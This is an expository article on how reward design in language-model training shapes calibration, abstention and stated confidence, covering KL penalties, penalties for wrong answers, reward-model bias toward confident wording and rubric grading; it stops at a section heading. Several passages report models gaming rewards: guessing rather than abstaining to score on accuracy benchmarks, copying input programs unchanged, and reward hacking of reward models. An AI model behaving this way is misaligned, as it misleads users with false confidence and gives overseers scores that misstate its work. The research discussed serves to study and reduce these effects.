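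*RL2ML* (Zheng, 2026) places both objectives in one family that weights each question by s^(−γ), with γ = 0 for ordinary reinforcement learning and γ = 1 for maximum likelihood. Zheng argues that γ = 1 is not always the best choice for a limited training run, because the best value depends on the measure of success and because heavy weights on rare successes make the updates noisier. Calibration, however, requires γ = 1. In the example with two diagnoses, the optimal odds of appendicitis are 1.5^(1/γ), so its probability is 69% at γ = 0.5, the correct 60% at γ = 1, and 55% at γ = 2. Generalized cross-entropy, the loss for noisy labels, gives the same formula with k = 1 − γ.

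Any graded reward also pushes a model towards one answer, because the expected reward is a weighted average over answers and the best policy concentrates on whatever scores highest on average. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, 2026) extends the logarithm to graded rewards. Its objective averages, over thresholds between 0 and 1, the log of the probability that a response scores above the threshold. In experiments on speeding up computer programs, models trained with GRPO and a similar method ended up copying the input program unchanged. With the logarithmic objective, the best of 1,024 attempts ran 7.7 times as fast.

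None of these objectives scores a confidence number the model writes next to its answer. The logarithm applies only to the probability of answering correctly, so stated confidence can drift as much as before.

### How far a KL penalty limits the damage

When training includes a KL penalty, the model maximises

Σ π(y) p(y) − β Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π₀(y)),

where π₀ stands for the starting model's probabilities and β sets the price of moving away from them. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the optimum in a few lines. Since the probabilities must add up to 1, the slope of this expression has to be the same for every answer, which means that p(y) − β ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) is the same constant for all of them. Solving for π gives

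π(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(p(y)/β).

*Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the formula to control theory in the 2000s and finds that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

Dividing the formula for one answer by the formula for another shows how far training shifts the odds:

ln(π(A)/π(B)) = ln(π₀(A)/π₀(B)) + (p(A) − p(B))/β.

The two diagnoses differ by 0.2 in expected reward, so with β = 0.1 the log-odds rise by 2. The starting odds of 1.5 become 1.5 × e² ≈ 11.1, so a calibrated 60/40 becomes about 92/8. This is well short of 100/0, but it overstates the chance of appendicitis by 32 percentage points.

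The table gives the optimum for other pairs of answers, assuming that the model starts out calibrated and that one of the two answers is always right.

| Actual chance of the likelier answer | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 55% | 57.5% | 76.9% | 99.996% |
| 60% | 64.7% | 91.7% | over 99.999% |
| 70% | 77.7% | 99.2% | over 99.999% |
| 90% | 95.2% | 99.996% | over 99.999% |

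Here the bound on the reward helps calibration. The expected rewards of two answers can't differ by more than the reward's range, so training can't shift the log-odds between them by more than that range divided by β. An unbounded reward would give no such guarantee. For a reward between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the limit is 10, enough to move even odds to a probability of 99.995%. Training reaches that limit only when one answer is always right and the other always wrong, in which case near-certainty is correct.

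The optimum depends on the size of the reward relative to β, so using a reward of 10 instead of 1, as *Tulu 3* does, has the same effect as dividing β by ten. Dymetman notes that some recent work drops the penalty, which brings back the all-or-nothing optimum.

The penalty also limits how far stated confidence drifts. At the optimum, the reward scales each response's probability by a factor that depends only on the answer, so among responses that give the same answer, each confidence number keeps the share it had in the starting model. The trained model would therefore be as well calibrated, or as overconfident, for each answer as the starting model was.

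These results assume that the network can represent the optimal policy. When it can, and each response is either right or wrong, a small β leads to a policy that removes the wrong responses and keeps the right ones in the starting model's proportions. Dymetman argues that real networks can't represent this policy exactly, and that a small β then favours concentrating probability on fewer outputs. In one of his examples, the starting model gives three right outputs 10%, 22% and 18%, and the other 50% goes to wrong ones. The network might instead reach either of two policies. The first nearly keeps the proportions among the right outputs but errs 7% of the time, while the second errs 2% of the time and puts 88% on a single output. Once β falls below about 0.06, the second policy scores higher on the objective, because its lower error rate outweighs the larger penalty for moving away from the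 starting model.

### A bounded reward that prices confidence

A small change to the right-or-wrong reward removes the push towards certainty and keeps the bound. Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026), in *Narrow Decision Models*, discuss a reward from eve-rlcd, an open project by Anthony Maio that trains a small model to choose among listed options. The model samples an answer a and receives

c − π(a),

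where c is 1 if a is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward always lies between −1 and 1. A right answer earns 0.4 if the model gave it 60% and only 0.01 if the model gave it 99%. A wrong answer costs 0.6 in the first case and 0.99 in the second.

If the model gives appendicitis a probability of 80% and the kidney stone 20%, the average reward is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 for answering appendicitis and 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 for answering kidney stone, so training moves probability back towards the kidney stone. At 60/40, both answers have an average reward of zero, and training stops moving probability between them. Under the plain right-or-wrong reward, the averages are 0.6 and 0.4 whatever the split, so training always moves probability towards appendicitis.

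Antunes and colleagues prove the general result in one line. The standard update multiplies each sampled answer's reward by ∇ ln π(a). Since π(a) ∇ ln π(a) = ∇π(a), the average update is

Σ π(a)(p(a) − π(a)) ∇ ln π(a) = Σ (p(a) − π(a)) ∇π(a) = −½ ∇ Σ (π(a) − p(a))².

The last sum is the expected Brier score over the answers, apart from a constant, so the average update is exactly half the gradient that lowers the Brier score. At the optimum, every answer gets a probability equal to its actual chance of being right.

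The proof assumes that the trainer treats the reward as a fixed number once it has sampled the answer, as standard algorithms do. If the trainer also differentiated the π(a) inside the reward when maximizing the expected reward, the penalty for confidence would count twice. The optimum for the two diagnoses would then be 55/45, which is underconfident.

The method is also easiest to apply when the model chooses from a fixed list, because the network then outputs π(a) directly. A language model that reasons before it answers can reach the same answer by many routes, so a trainer would have to estimate π(a) from repeated samples. Antunes and colleagues train on the scoring rule directly, since they know the correct label for every example. They see the reward as useful when a system learns only whether its choice was right, for example when an office forwards a letter to one department and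 never finds out which other department would have been correct.

Both rewards are bounded, and they differ only in the term −π(a), which penalizes the model for its confidence in the answer it gives. The optimum for the two diagnoses is 60/40 with this penalty and 100/0 without it. A right-or-wrong reward therefore produces certainty because it lacks the penalty, not because it is bounded.

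## Abstention and the price of a wrong answer

The right-or-wrong reward also affects whether a model answers. Since an error earns no less than "I don't know", guessing can raise the model's reward but never lower it. With a penalty for wrong answers, guessing has a higher expected reward than abstaining only if the answer is likely enough to be correct, and the size of the penalty determines how likely that is.

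### Why guessing pays when silence earns nothing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students who guess in an exam. The researchers asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, told it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. A random date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so if a correct answer scores one point and a wrong answer or an abstention scores zero, guessing scores 0.0027 points more on average than abstaining.

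Under a right-or-wrong reward, abstention is never the best response, regardless of beliefs about the answer. The proof requires only that the list of plausible responses is finite and contains a right one, which guarantees that at least one response has a chance above zero of being right.

The incentive to guess is weak when p, the chance that the model's best guess is right, is small. At p = 0.3, moving one percentage point of probability from abstention to that guess adds 0.003 to the expected reward. On questions the model never gets right, errors and abstentions earn the same reward, so there is no incentive to choose one over the other. If training makes a model guess on those questions, the guessing must have generalised from questions where it sometimes worked.

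Kalai and colleagues apply the argument mainly to benchmarks. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which "I don't know" might get 3 or 4 points, while a fair answer with factual errors might get 5 or 6. Developers choose data, algorithms and models partly based on such scores, so a benchmark can encourage guessing even if nobody trains on it directly.

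In the journal version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and left the other 63.2% unanswered. Accuracy alone ranks o4-mini higher, but subtracting just 0.09 points for each wrong answer would reverse the order.

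### The threshold that a penalty sets

Suppose a right answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L. Answering then earns

p − (1 − p)L

on average, which is above zero when p > L/(1 + L). To set a threshold t, a trainer therefore needs a penalty of L = t/(1 − t). The table gives the threshold for five penalties and the average reward for an answer with a 70% chance of being right. The last column shows the threshold if the training code clips every reward below −1 to −1.

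| Penalty L | Answering pays above | Average reward at p = 70% | Threshold after clipping at −1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% | 0.70 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% | 0.40 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% | −0.20 | 50% |
| 9 | 90% | −2.00 | 50% |
| 99 | 99% | −29.00 | 50% |

Clipping makes the last four penalties equal. If a developer sets L = 9 so that a model will answer only when it is more than 90% confident, the clipped reward favors answering whenever confidence is above 50%. An answer with 70% confidence then has an expected reward of 0.40 instead of −2.

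These penalties still push the model towards certainty. For the patients with a 60% chance of appendicitis, answering "appendicitis" earns 0.2 on average at L = 1 and −0.6 at L = 3. The best policy is to give that diagnosis every time at L = 1 and to abstain every time at L = 3. As before, a 60/40 split between the two diagnoses is never optimal. With the penalty, a model's decision to answer shows that p is probably above t, but the model isn't rewarded for showing how far above.

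### Keeping the threshold within a bound

A high threshold doesn't require a large penalty. If a right answer earns r, abstaining earns a and a wrong answer earns w, answering pays when pr + (1 − p)w > a, or

p > (a − w)/(r − w).

The threshold depends only on where a lies between w and r. Clipping at −1 lowers the threshold because it raises w and leaves a at 0. A trainer can instead keep w at −1 and raise a. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* gives such a reward, with 1 for a right answer, 2t − 1 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, so the threshold is (2t − 1 + 1)/2 = t. Kalai and colleagues use the same reward on a scale from 0 to 1, where abstaining earns t. They find this version easier to explain, since a student who gets 75% credit for a blank answer can see that guessing improves their expected score only if they are more than 75%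 confident.

The bound has a cost, which grows with the threshold:

| Threshold t | Reward for abstaining | Gain from a right answer over abstaining | Loss from a wrong answer compared with abstaining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 75% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 0.02 | 1.98 |

If the best and worst rewards differ by W and the confidence threshold for answering is t, a right answer can earn at most W(1 − t) more than abstaining. With W = 2 and a threshold of 90%, that maximum is 0.2.

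The size of the reward gain matters when other terms, such as a KL penalty, compete with it. If an answer has a 95% chance of being right and the threshold is 90%, answering earns 0.5 more than abstaining on average with the penalty of 9, but only 0.1 more with the bounded reward. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the starting odds of answering by e⁵ ≈ 148 with the penalty of 9 and by e ≈ 2.7 with the bounded reward. Under the bounded reward, a model that starts out abstaining too often would therefore still abstain on many questions it should answer. The bounded reward still discourages bad guesses, since an answer with a 50% chance of being right earns 0.8 less on average than abstaining, which divides the odds of answering by about 3,000.

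High thresholds also require a reliable checker, whether or not the reward is bounded. If the checker rejects 5% of right answers, no answer has more than a 95% chance of earning the reward, so a model with a 99% threshold does best by never answering.

### Stating the penalty in the prompt

*Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) tested whether telling a model the penalty for a wrong answer is enough to change how often it abstains, as it might be if the model already estimates its own chance of being right. The study gave 11 frontier models questions from school mathematics, medical exams and graduate-level science, with prompts that allowed abstention and stated penalties of 1, 5, 25 or 100 points. The models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong, and neither rate changed much as the penalty rose. At a penalty of 100, a model that answers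 everything and gets 10% wrong averages −9.1 points per question, while one that always abstains scores 0.

Kalai and colleagues found a stronger response on SimpleQA when they told four models released in 2025 the reward for abstaining, using thresholds of 0, 50, 75 and 90%. They report that, with one exception, the models abstained more as the threshold rose. They also tried a simple check in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges the answers inconsistent. The table gives average scores with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer.

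| Model | Scoring not stated | Scoring stated | Scoring stated, with the check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Telling the models how answers would be scored helped all of them, and adding the check helped further, so the models had information about their own reliability that they did not use when given the instruction alone. Without the check, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by never answering. The two studies used different models and questions, which may explain why one found almost no response and the other a response that was too small.

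### Training with a fixed penalty

Mohamadi and colleagues then put the penalty into the reward. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on logic puzzles about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth. The reward was 1 for a right solution, 0 for "I don't know" and −L for a wrong solution, with L fixed separately for each model.

With no penalty for wrong answers (L = 0), the model almost never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With penalties of 1, 2 and 5, wrong answers fell below 2%. These models abstained on 60 to 95% of the hard puzzles but only 5 to 10% of the easy ones, so they had learned to distinguish the two. The model with L = 10 at one point abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles, but this rate later fell to about 10%.

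With L = 20, the model ended up always abstaining. Its threshold for answering was 95%, and few of its answers could have been that reliable early in training. A model that always abstains stops learning, because every attempt at a puzzle gets the same reward of 0 and none beats the group's average. This probably explains why the model never recovered, though the experiment doesn't test it.

The results on competition mathematics were less clear. Mohamadi and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on the harder levels of the MATH dataset. Between L = 0 and L = 10, wrong answers fell from 11.4% to 2.75%, abstentions rose from almost none to 34%, and accuracy on the questions the model answered rose from 88.6% to 95.8%.

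As the error rate fell, so did the share of questions answered correctly, from about 89% to 63%. If the two models were equally able, the cautious one abstained on questions that it would have got right about 75% of the time. Abstaining on those questions is sensible at L = 10, where the confidence threshold for answering is 91%. With that penalty, the cautious model scores an average of 0.35 per question, and the model trained without a penalty scores −0.25. At L = 1 the drop in correct answers was much smaller, with 87.6% of questions right and 6.25% wrong.

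The L = 1 model's abstentions were partly due to chance. When the researchers repeated a logic puzzle each time the model abstained, up to 64 attempts in all, abstentions fell from 19.5% to 0.5% and right answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5%, but wrong answers rose too. A user who keeps asking until the model answers therefore undoes some of the penalty's effect.

Mohamadi and colleagues describe TruthRL (2026) as training with a fixed three-valued reward close to the case L = 1, so its threshold is near 50%. Jha and colleagues (2026) keep 1 and −1 for right and wrong answers and vary the reward for abstaining from −0.95 to 0.3, which raises the threshold from 2.5% to 65%. Abstain-R1 (2026) instead deals with questions that nobody could answer from the information given, and rewards the model for abstaining and explaining what is missing.

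A developer could also train a model to state its confidence and apply the threshold afterwards. Mohamadi and colleagues compared their models with one trained on a reward that, like that of Damani and colleagues, combines correctness with the Brier score. The two approaches did equally well when errors carried no penalty, but the models trained with a fixed penalty scored higher when errors were penalized, especially when the penalty was large. However, that approach needed a separate model for each penalty, whereas one model that states its confidence can serve every threshold.

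### Training one model for every threshold

A single model could in principle learn to adjust its caution to a threshold in the prompt. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* reports an attempt to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct to do this. For each training example, the researchers drew a threshold t at random between 0 and 1, set the penalty for a wrong answer at t/(1 − t), and stated both the threshold and the scoring in the prompt. They trained with GRPO on mathematics problems and tested the model on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong school students.

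The model abstained about as often at low values of the threshold t as at high ones. At t = 0, where abstaining can never help, it abstained so much that its accuracy was often lower than that of a model trained with the right-or-wrong reward. At t = 1, where the model should answer only if it is certain, it still gave some wrong answers. Training reduced wrong answers overall, but the ratio of right to wrong answers hardly improved as t rose.

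The researchers blame the noise that random thresholds add to training. The size of the penalties may also have contributed. If a model ignores the stated t, its reward depends on the average penalty. The average of t/(1 − t) over all t between 0 and 1 is infinite, because the penalty grows so fast near 1, so such a model would do best by always abstaining. With the bounded reward, the average reward for abstaining is 0, so the same model would do best by answering whenever p is above 50%. Both rewards set the same threshold for each stated t, but the bounded one multiplies the differences between rewards by 2(1 − t), which keeps the highest thresholds from dominating. This can't be the whole explanation, since GRPO usually divides by the spread of rewards within each group, which already limits the effect of one very large penalty.

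Mohamadi and colleagues had partial success with a similar design on MATH. They drew the penalty L from 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10 and stated it in the prompt. The abstention rate rose by only 8 percentage points as the stated penalty increased from 0 to 10, compared with 34 points between the separately trained models. A model trained with L fixed at 3.6, the average of the five values, did slightly better than the adjustable one. The adjustable model had apparently learned to behave much as if the penalty were always 3.6, which gives a threshold of 78%.

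After random thresholds failed, the first team asked the model to state its confidence and averaged the bounded reward over all thresholds. Tan and colleagues prove that, under such averages, a dishonest report never has a higher expected reward than an honest one.

### Objections to the guessing account

Models may still guess even as they become more accurate or gain access to search. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no available answer. Kalai and colleagues add that their result about graders also holds for models with search. When a search finds nothing conclusive, a right-or-wrong reward still favours guessing.

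False statements are not inevitable once a language model can abstain. A system that answers from a fixed list of facts and otherwise says "I don't know" makes none. Others argue that such errors are inevitable, and pretraining gives this view some support. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a calibrated base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

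This reply implies, oddly, that a model without such errors must be poorly calibrated. Kalai and colleagues call a model "calibrated" here if the probability it gives to its likelier responses matches the share of those responses in the training text. A model that says "I don't know" much more often than the phrase appears in its training text is poorly calibrated in this sense, but its stated confidence can still be accurate.

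Kalai and colleagues concede that their proposed remedy, stating the penalty in each benchmark question, has drawbacks. Users rarely state a confidence threshold, and the harm from an error depends on the situation. A wrong guess about an acronym does less harm than one about the load limit of a lift. They defend explicit penalties because a model can then guess in an exam without having to guess elsewhere. When they told both OpenAI models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%, so GPT-5-mini, the more cautious model, no longer had lower accuracy.

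A simpler reform would keep the existing scoring and report calibration alongside accuracy. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense propose this and consider it compatible with changing the scores. Kalai and colleagues object to using calibration error to measure false statements, because a model that answered every question wrongly and stated 0% confidence each time would have a calibration error of zero. They also doubt that extra measures can offset the many primary scores that reward guessing.

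It is harder to tell how much of the guessing in current models comes from these incentives. Developers of frontier models don't publish their reward functions, as Mohamadi and colleagues note, so outsiders can't check whether training gives abstentions the same reward as errors. Developers can also release cautious models even though accuracy benchmarks penalise them. GPT-5-mini, for example, left 63% of questions unanswered.

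## Reward models and rubric graders

Penalizing wrong answers requires knowing which answers are wrong. Requests for legal advice or an explanation of a rash have no answer key, so developers use another network to score the model's answers. The scorer can be a reward model trained on human preferences, or a language model that checks each answer against a rubric (a list of criteria with points). Developers often bound these scores, but a bound doesn't determine whether confident wording scores higher than cautious wording.

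### How preferences become a score

For each pair of answers that people have compared, the loss that trains a reward model R is

−ln σ(R(chosen) − R(rejected)), where σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)).

The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal and 0.13 when the chosen answer leads by 2 points. This is log loss for predicting which answer people will choose. If a is the share of comparisons in which people choose answer A over answer B, the expected loss is lowest when A leads by ln(a/(1 − a)). That lead is 0.41 points at 60%, 2.2 at 90% and 4.6 at 99%, and it grows without limit as a approaches 100%.

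A reward model that reaches this optimum is calibrated about preferences, which may differ from correctness. Even a slight preference for confident wording can have a large effect. Suppose people choose the unhedged version of two otherwise identical answers 55% of the time, so the reward model scores it 0.2 points higher. Under a KL penalty with β = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the unhedged version by e² ≈ 7.4. A model that used the two versions equally often before training would use the unhedged one 88% of the time afterward.

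### Why engineers bound the score

Reward clipping is older than language models. In the 2010s, DeepMind trained agents on dozens of Atari games whose points differed greatly in scale, and it clipped each reward to between −1 and 1 so that it could use the same training settings for every game. Hado van Hasselt and colleagues objected in 2016 that clipping changes the objective. In Ms. Pac-Man, a pellet is worth 10 points and a ghost at least 200, but after clipping both are worth 1, so the agent learns to collect many rewards instead of large ones. Their alternative, Pop-Art, leaves the rewards unchanged and rescales the values the network learns to predict.

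In RLHF, reward scale also matters for PPO's critic, a second network that learns to predict future rewards. The critic trains on squared error, so very large rewards can destabilize its predictions and therefore the updates to the language model. Engineers also bound rewards to limit reward hacking, in which a model raises its score by exploiting flaws in the reward model. Very high scores are often a sign of reward hacking.

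In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) recommend a bounded reward that rises quickly at first and then levels off. They subtract a reference answer's score from the new answer's score and apply the sigmoid function σ to the difference. The result is the reward model's estimate of the chance that people would prefer the new answer to the reference. An answer that scores 2 points above the reference earns 0.88, compared with 0.98 for 4 points and 0.9997 for 8 points.

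In one experiment, researchers trained Gemma2-2B with PPO on either unbounded reward scores or scores squashed into a bounded range. Another model then compared each trained model's answers with those of the supervised model it started from. After one epoch, the length-adjusted win rate was 0.1% with unbounded scores and 71% with squashed scores. In a separate test, lowering a fixed ceiling on the reward also reduced reward hacking.

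The model trained with scores clipped to within one standard deviation of their running average won 0% of comparisons. Clipping may have failed because the limits follow the average, so they can rise along with the scores. The squashed reward helped less with GRPO, which has no critic, so part of the benefit probably comes from stabilising the critic.

Squashing keeps scores in the same order, so a preference for confident wording remains, but it shrinks the differences between high scores. Going from the reference score to 2 points above it adds 0.38 to the reward, while going from 4 to 6 points above it adds only 0.016. Once an answer scores well, the model therefore has less incentive to sound more confident, and also less incentive to correct a remaining error.

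### The test of stated confidence

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) first compared models before and after training on human preferences. They asked each model to rate its confidence from 0 to 10 after answering common-sense questions. The models gave a range of ratings before this training and mostly ratings near 10 after it.

To find the cause, the researchers took pairs of answers from RewardBench, a benchmark where one answer in each pair is known to be better. They added an instruction asking for a confidence rating and appended a random rating to each answer, from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low. They compared identical answers with different ratings, and better answers that had low ratings with worse answers that had high ones. The table gives their counts as percentages, and its last row is for a corrected version of the second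 reward model.

| Reward model | Better answer wins, no ratings | Better answer wins with low rating against high | High rating wins on the same better answer | High rating wins on the same worse answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 92% | 41% | 97% | 87% |
| Llama-3-8b-rm-mixture | 83% | 48% | 97% | 94% |
| Tulu-2-DPO-7B | 75% | 64% | 60% | 59% |
| Llama-3-8b-rm-mixture, corrected | 82% | 69% | 64% | 38% |

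A high rating is appropriate for a good answer, so the problem is mainly in the last column. In about nine cases out of ten, the first two reward models gave bad answers a higher score when they claimed high confidence. The bias was much weaker in Tulu-2-DPO-7B, a model trained with direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model, and the trained model's probabilities can then serve as a reward.

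Reward models may have acquired the bias by generalising from the wording of preferred answers. It probably didn't come from people comparing confidence ratings, because preference datasets rarely include any.

### Two corrections and their results

Leng and colleagues propose two corrections, neither of which needs an answer key. The first fine-tunes a trained reward model on chosen and rejected answers with random ratings attached. One term of the loss trains the model to score a chosen answer higher when its rating is high, and the other trains it to score a rejected answer higher when its rating is low.

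If an answer has probability p of being the chosen kind, this loss is lowest when the reward for the high rating exceeds the reward for the low one by ln(p/(1 − p)). The high rating therefore gets more reward whenever p is above 50%, whether p is 55% or 95%. Because the ratings within each group are random, the loss doesn't train the reward model to distinguish a 7 from a 10.

The second correction leaves the reward model unchanged. It removes the rating from the answer, gets a score r for the answer alone, and pays

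r + 2(r − m)(s − 0.5),

where m is a running average of past scores and s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. If an answer scores 1 point above average, stating full confidence adds 1 and stating zero confidence subtracts 1. For an answer 1 point below average, the signs are reversed.

This formula is linear in s, so it has the same flaw as the linear score. If an answer has a 70% chance of scoring 1 point above average and a 30% chance of scoring 1 point below, the average adjustment is 0.8(s − 0.5), which is highest at s = 1. Both corrections discourage high confidence in answers that are probably bad, but neither makes 70% the best confidence to report in this example.

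The researchers trained Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B with PPO on 20,480 prompts and tested them on six datasets covering mathematics, science, common sense, counting, professional exams and popular misconceptions. The table gives the ECE of the models' stated confidence, averaged over the six datasets.

| Training | Llama3-8B, direct answers | Llama3-8B, with reasoning | Mistral-7B, direct answers | Mistral-7B, with reasoning |
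| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| PPO | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| PPO, some prompts ask for a rating | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| PPO, corrected reward model | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| PPO, corrected reward calculation | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

Leng and colleagues found mixed evidence for their conclusion that ordinary PPO worsens calibration. ECE was higher after PPO than after supervised fine-tuning in only 11 of the 24 combinations of model, prompt style and dataset. One reason is that PPO also raised accuracy, which narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy. For Llama3-8B with reasoning, accuracy rose from 58% to 64% on average.

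The third row is a better test of the reward model's bias, because there the uncorrected reward model scored ratings during training. Compared with ordinary PPO, this raised the average ECE by about 0.05 for Llama3-8B and made almost no difference for Mistral-7B.

Both corrections lowered the average ECE in every setting, and scores on two tests of general ability stayed close to those of ordinary PPO. But the confidence ratings became only slightly better at separating right answers from wrong ones, if at all. The average AUROC rose from 0.56 to about 0.60 for Mistral-7B with reasoning and changed by less than 0.03 elsewhere. The corrections seem mainly to have lowered the ratings overall, and they left severe overconfidence on some tasks. When Llama3-8B answered school mathematics problems directly, it got about 10% right, and even with the second correction it stated about 91% confidence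 on average.

The researchers also added the first correction's loss to DPO training for Mistral-7B. With reasoning, the average ECE fell from 0.33 to 0.18. Ordinary DPO on the same additional data lowered it to 0.24, so only part of the improvement came from the confidence terms.

### How people and model judges treat hedging

If human raters mark down hedged answers, a reward model will learn to do the same. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) examined four datasets of human preferences used to train an open reward model. Hedging phrases appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts, so raters seemed to dislike hedging without favouring certainty. The difference in hedging is small, and raters may have rejected some hedged texts because they were wrong.

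The reward model's scores differed much more. It gave openings such as "I think it's" an average of −1.86, compared with 0.82 for expressions of certainty and 4.03 for plain statements, which don't indicate any level of confidence. In the same study, users relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on expressions of certainty. Training that only removes hedges can therefore still mislead users.

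*One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on four sets of questions. In 15 of the 20 combinations, a hedged right answer outscored an unhedged wrong answer less than half the time. In 19 of the 20, adding a hedge to a wrong answer raised its score less than half the time. With Skywork-Llama-8B on school mathematics, a hedge raised the score of a wrong answer in 0.7% of cases before a correction called nulling and in 60% after it.

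A reward could in principle favour hedging when an answer is doubtful. Suppose hedging lowers the reward by a points when the answer is right and raises it by b points when the answer is wrong. If p is the probability that the answer is right, hedging raises the expected reward when p is below b/(a + b). But if a reward model also gives wrong answers lower scores when they are hedged, b is negative, and hedging lowers the expected reward however doubtful the answer is.

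Language models that act as judges often show a similar bias. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) gave five models a question, a reference answer and an answer to mark as right or wrong. Adding a hedge didn't change the answer's content, so the mark should have stayed the same. When hedges were added to correct answers written by GPT-4, GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge fell from 92.7% to 73.7%, and Llama-3-8B's fell from 95.0% to 47.8%. GPT-4-turbo's accuracy instead rose from 86.5% to 88.5%. In a smaller test with 100 answers, human judges were about equally accurate on unhedged answers (87.3%) and hedged ones (87.0%).

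That test is consistent with the bias in the preference data, because the people in it were checking answers against a reference. Someone choosing the more helpful of two answers has no reference and may take a confident tone as a sign of knowledge. The model judges also had a reference, and most still marked down hedged answers. A trainer who uses such a judge can therefore penalise hedging even when the written instructions ask only about correctness.

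### Rubric scores and where the clipping happens

A rubric states what each answer should contain. HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations, uses criteria written by physicians, each worth between −10 and 10 points. A grading model decides which criteria an answer meets. The score is the sum of the points for those criteria divided by the total positive points available. A perfect answer scores 1, and an answer with serious errors can score below 0.

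Accounts differ on whether HealthBench clips this score to between 0 and 1 for each response or after averaging over all responses. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) gives code that clips the score for each response. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), which adopted HealthBench's scoring for legal and financial questions, describes clipping the mean. *InclusionMed* (2026) likewise reports that HealthBench Professional, a related benchmark, clips only the final mean.

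Suppose a model's two responses score 0.8 and −0.4. Clipping the mean at zero gives 0.2, while clipping each response first gives (0.8 + 0)/2 = 0.4. If the second response had scored −0.8, clipping the mean would give 0, but clipping each response would still give 0.4. Clipping each response therefore removes any penalty below zero, while clipping the mean usually leaves the penalty for each error intact.

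Some rubrics do have a floor for each response. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) divides 100 points equally among the criteria for each aspect of quality. For some aspects, a response loses half a criterion's points for an error and none for an omission. The total for each aspect can't fall below 0. By contrast, *Beyond Fluency* (2026), a benchmark for Saudi dialect and culture, allows negative scores so that a fabricated answer can score worse than an unhelpful one.

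Those are evaluations, but trainers also use rubrics as rewards. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, test two ways of doing this. In the explicit version, a grader checks each criterion separately, and the reward is

Σ w c / Σ w,

where w is a criterion's weight and c is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 otherwise. Essential criteria have a weight of 1, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls 0.9. Pitfalls are worded positively, as in "The response avoids misinformation", so the reward stays between 0 and 1 without clipping. In the implicit version, the grader reads the whole rubric and gives a single rating from 1 to 10, which the trainer rescales to between 0 and 1.

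Suppose a rubric has two essential criteria, one important, one optional and one pitfall, for a total weight of 3.9. Failing the pitfall lowers the score by 0.9/3.9 = 0.23. The grader can apply this penalty only once, so if one false statement is enough to trigger it, nine more don't lower the score further under that criterion. A checklist can therefore limit the total penalty for errors even when no one clips the score.

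*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) uses a formula that also allows negative weights. An answer earns the weight of each positive criterion it meets and the absolute weight of each negative criterion it avoids. The reward is the sum of these divided by the total of all absolute weights. If S is the ordinary signed total, P the sum of the positive weights and N the sum of the absolute negative weights, the reward equals (S + N)/(P + N).

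This reward stays between 0 and 1, but on any one prompt it is just S shifted and rescaled, so it gives the same incentives as the unclipped total. *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) instead divides the signed total by the positive weights alone. A trainer can thus bound a rubric reward by rescaling it, without clipping it, and keep every penalty.

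### What a doubtful claim earns

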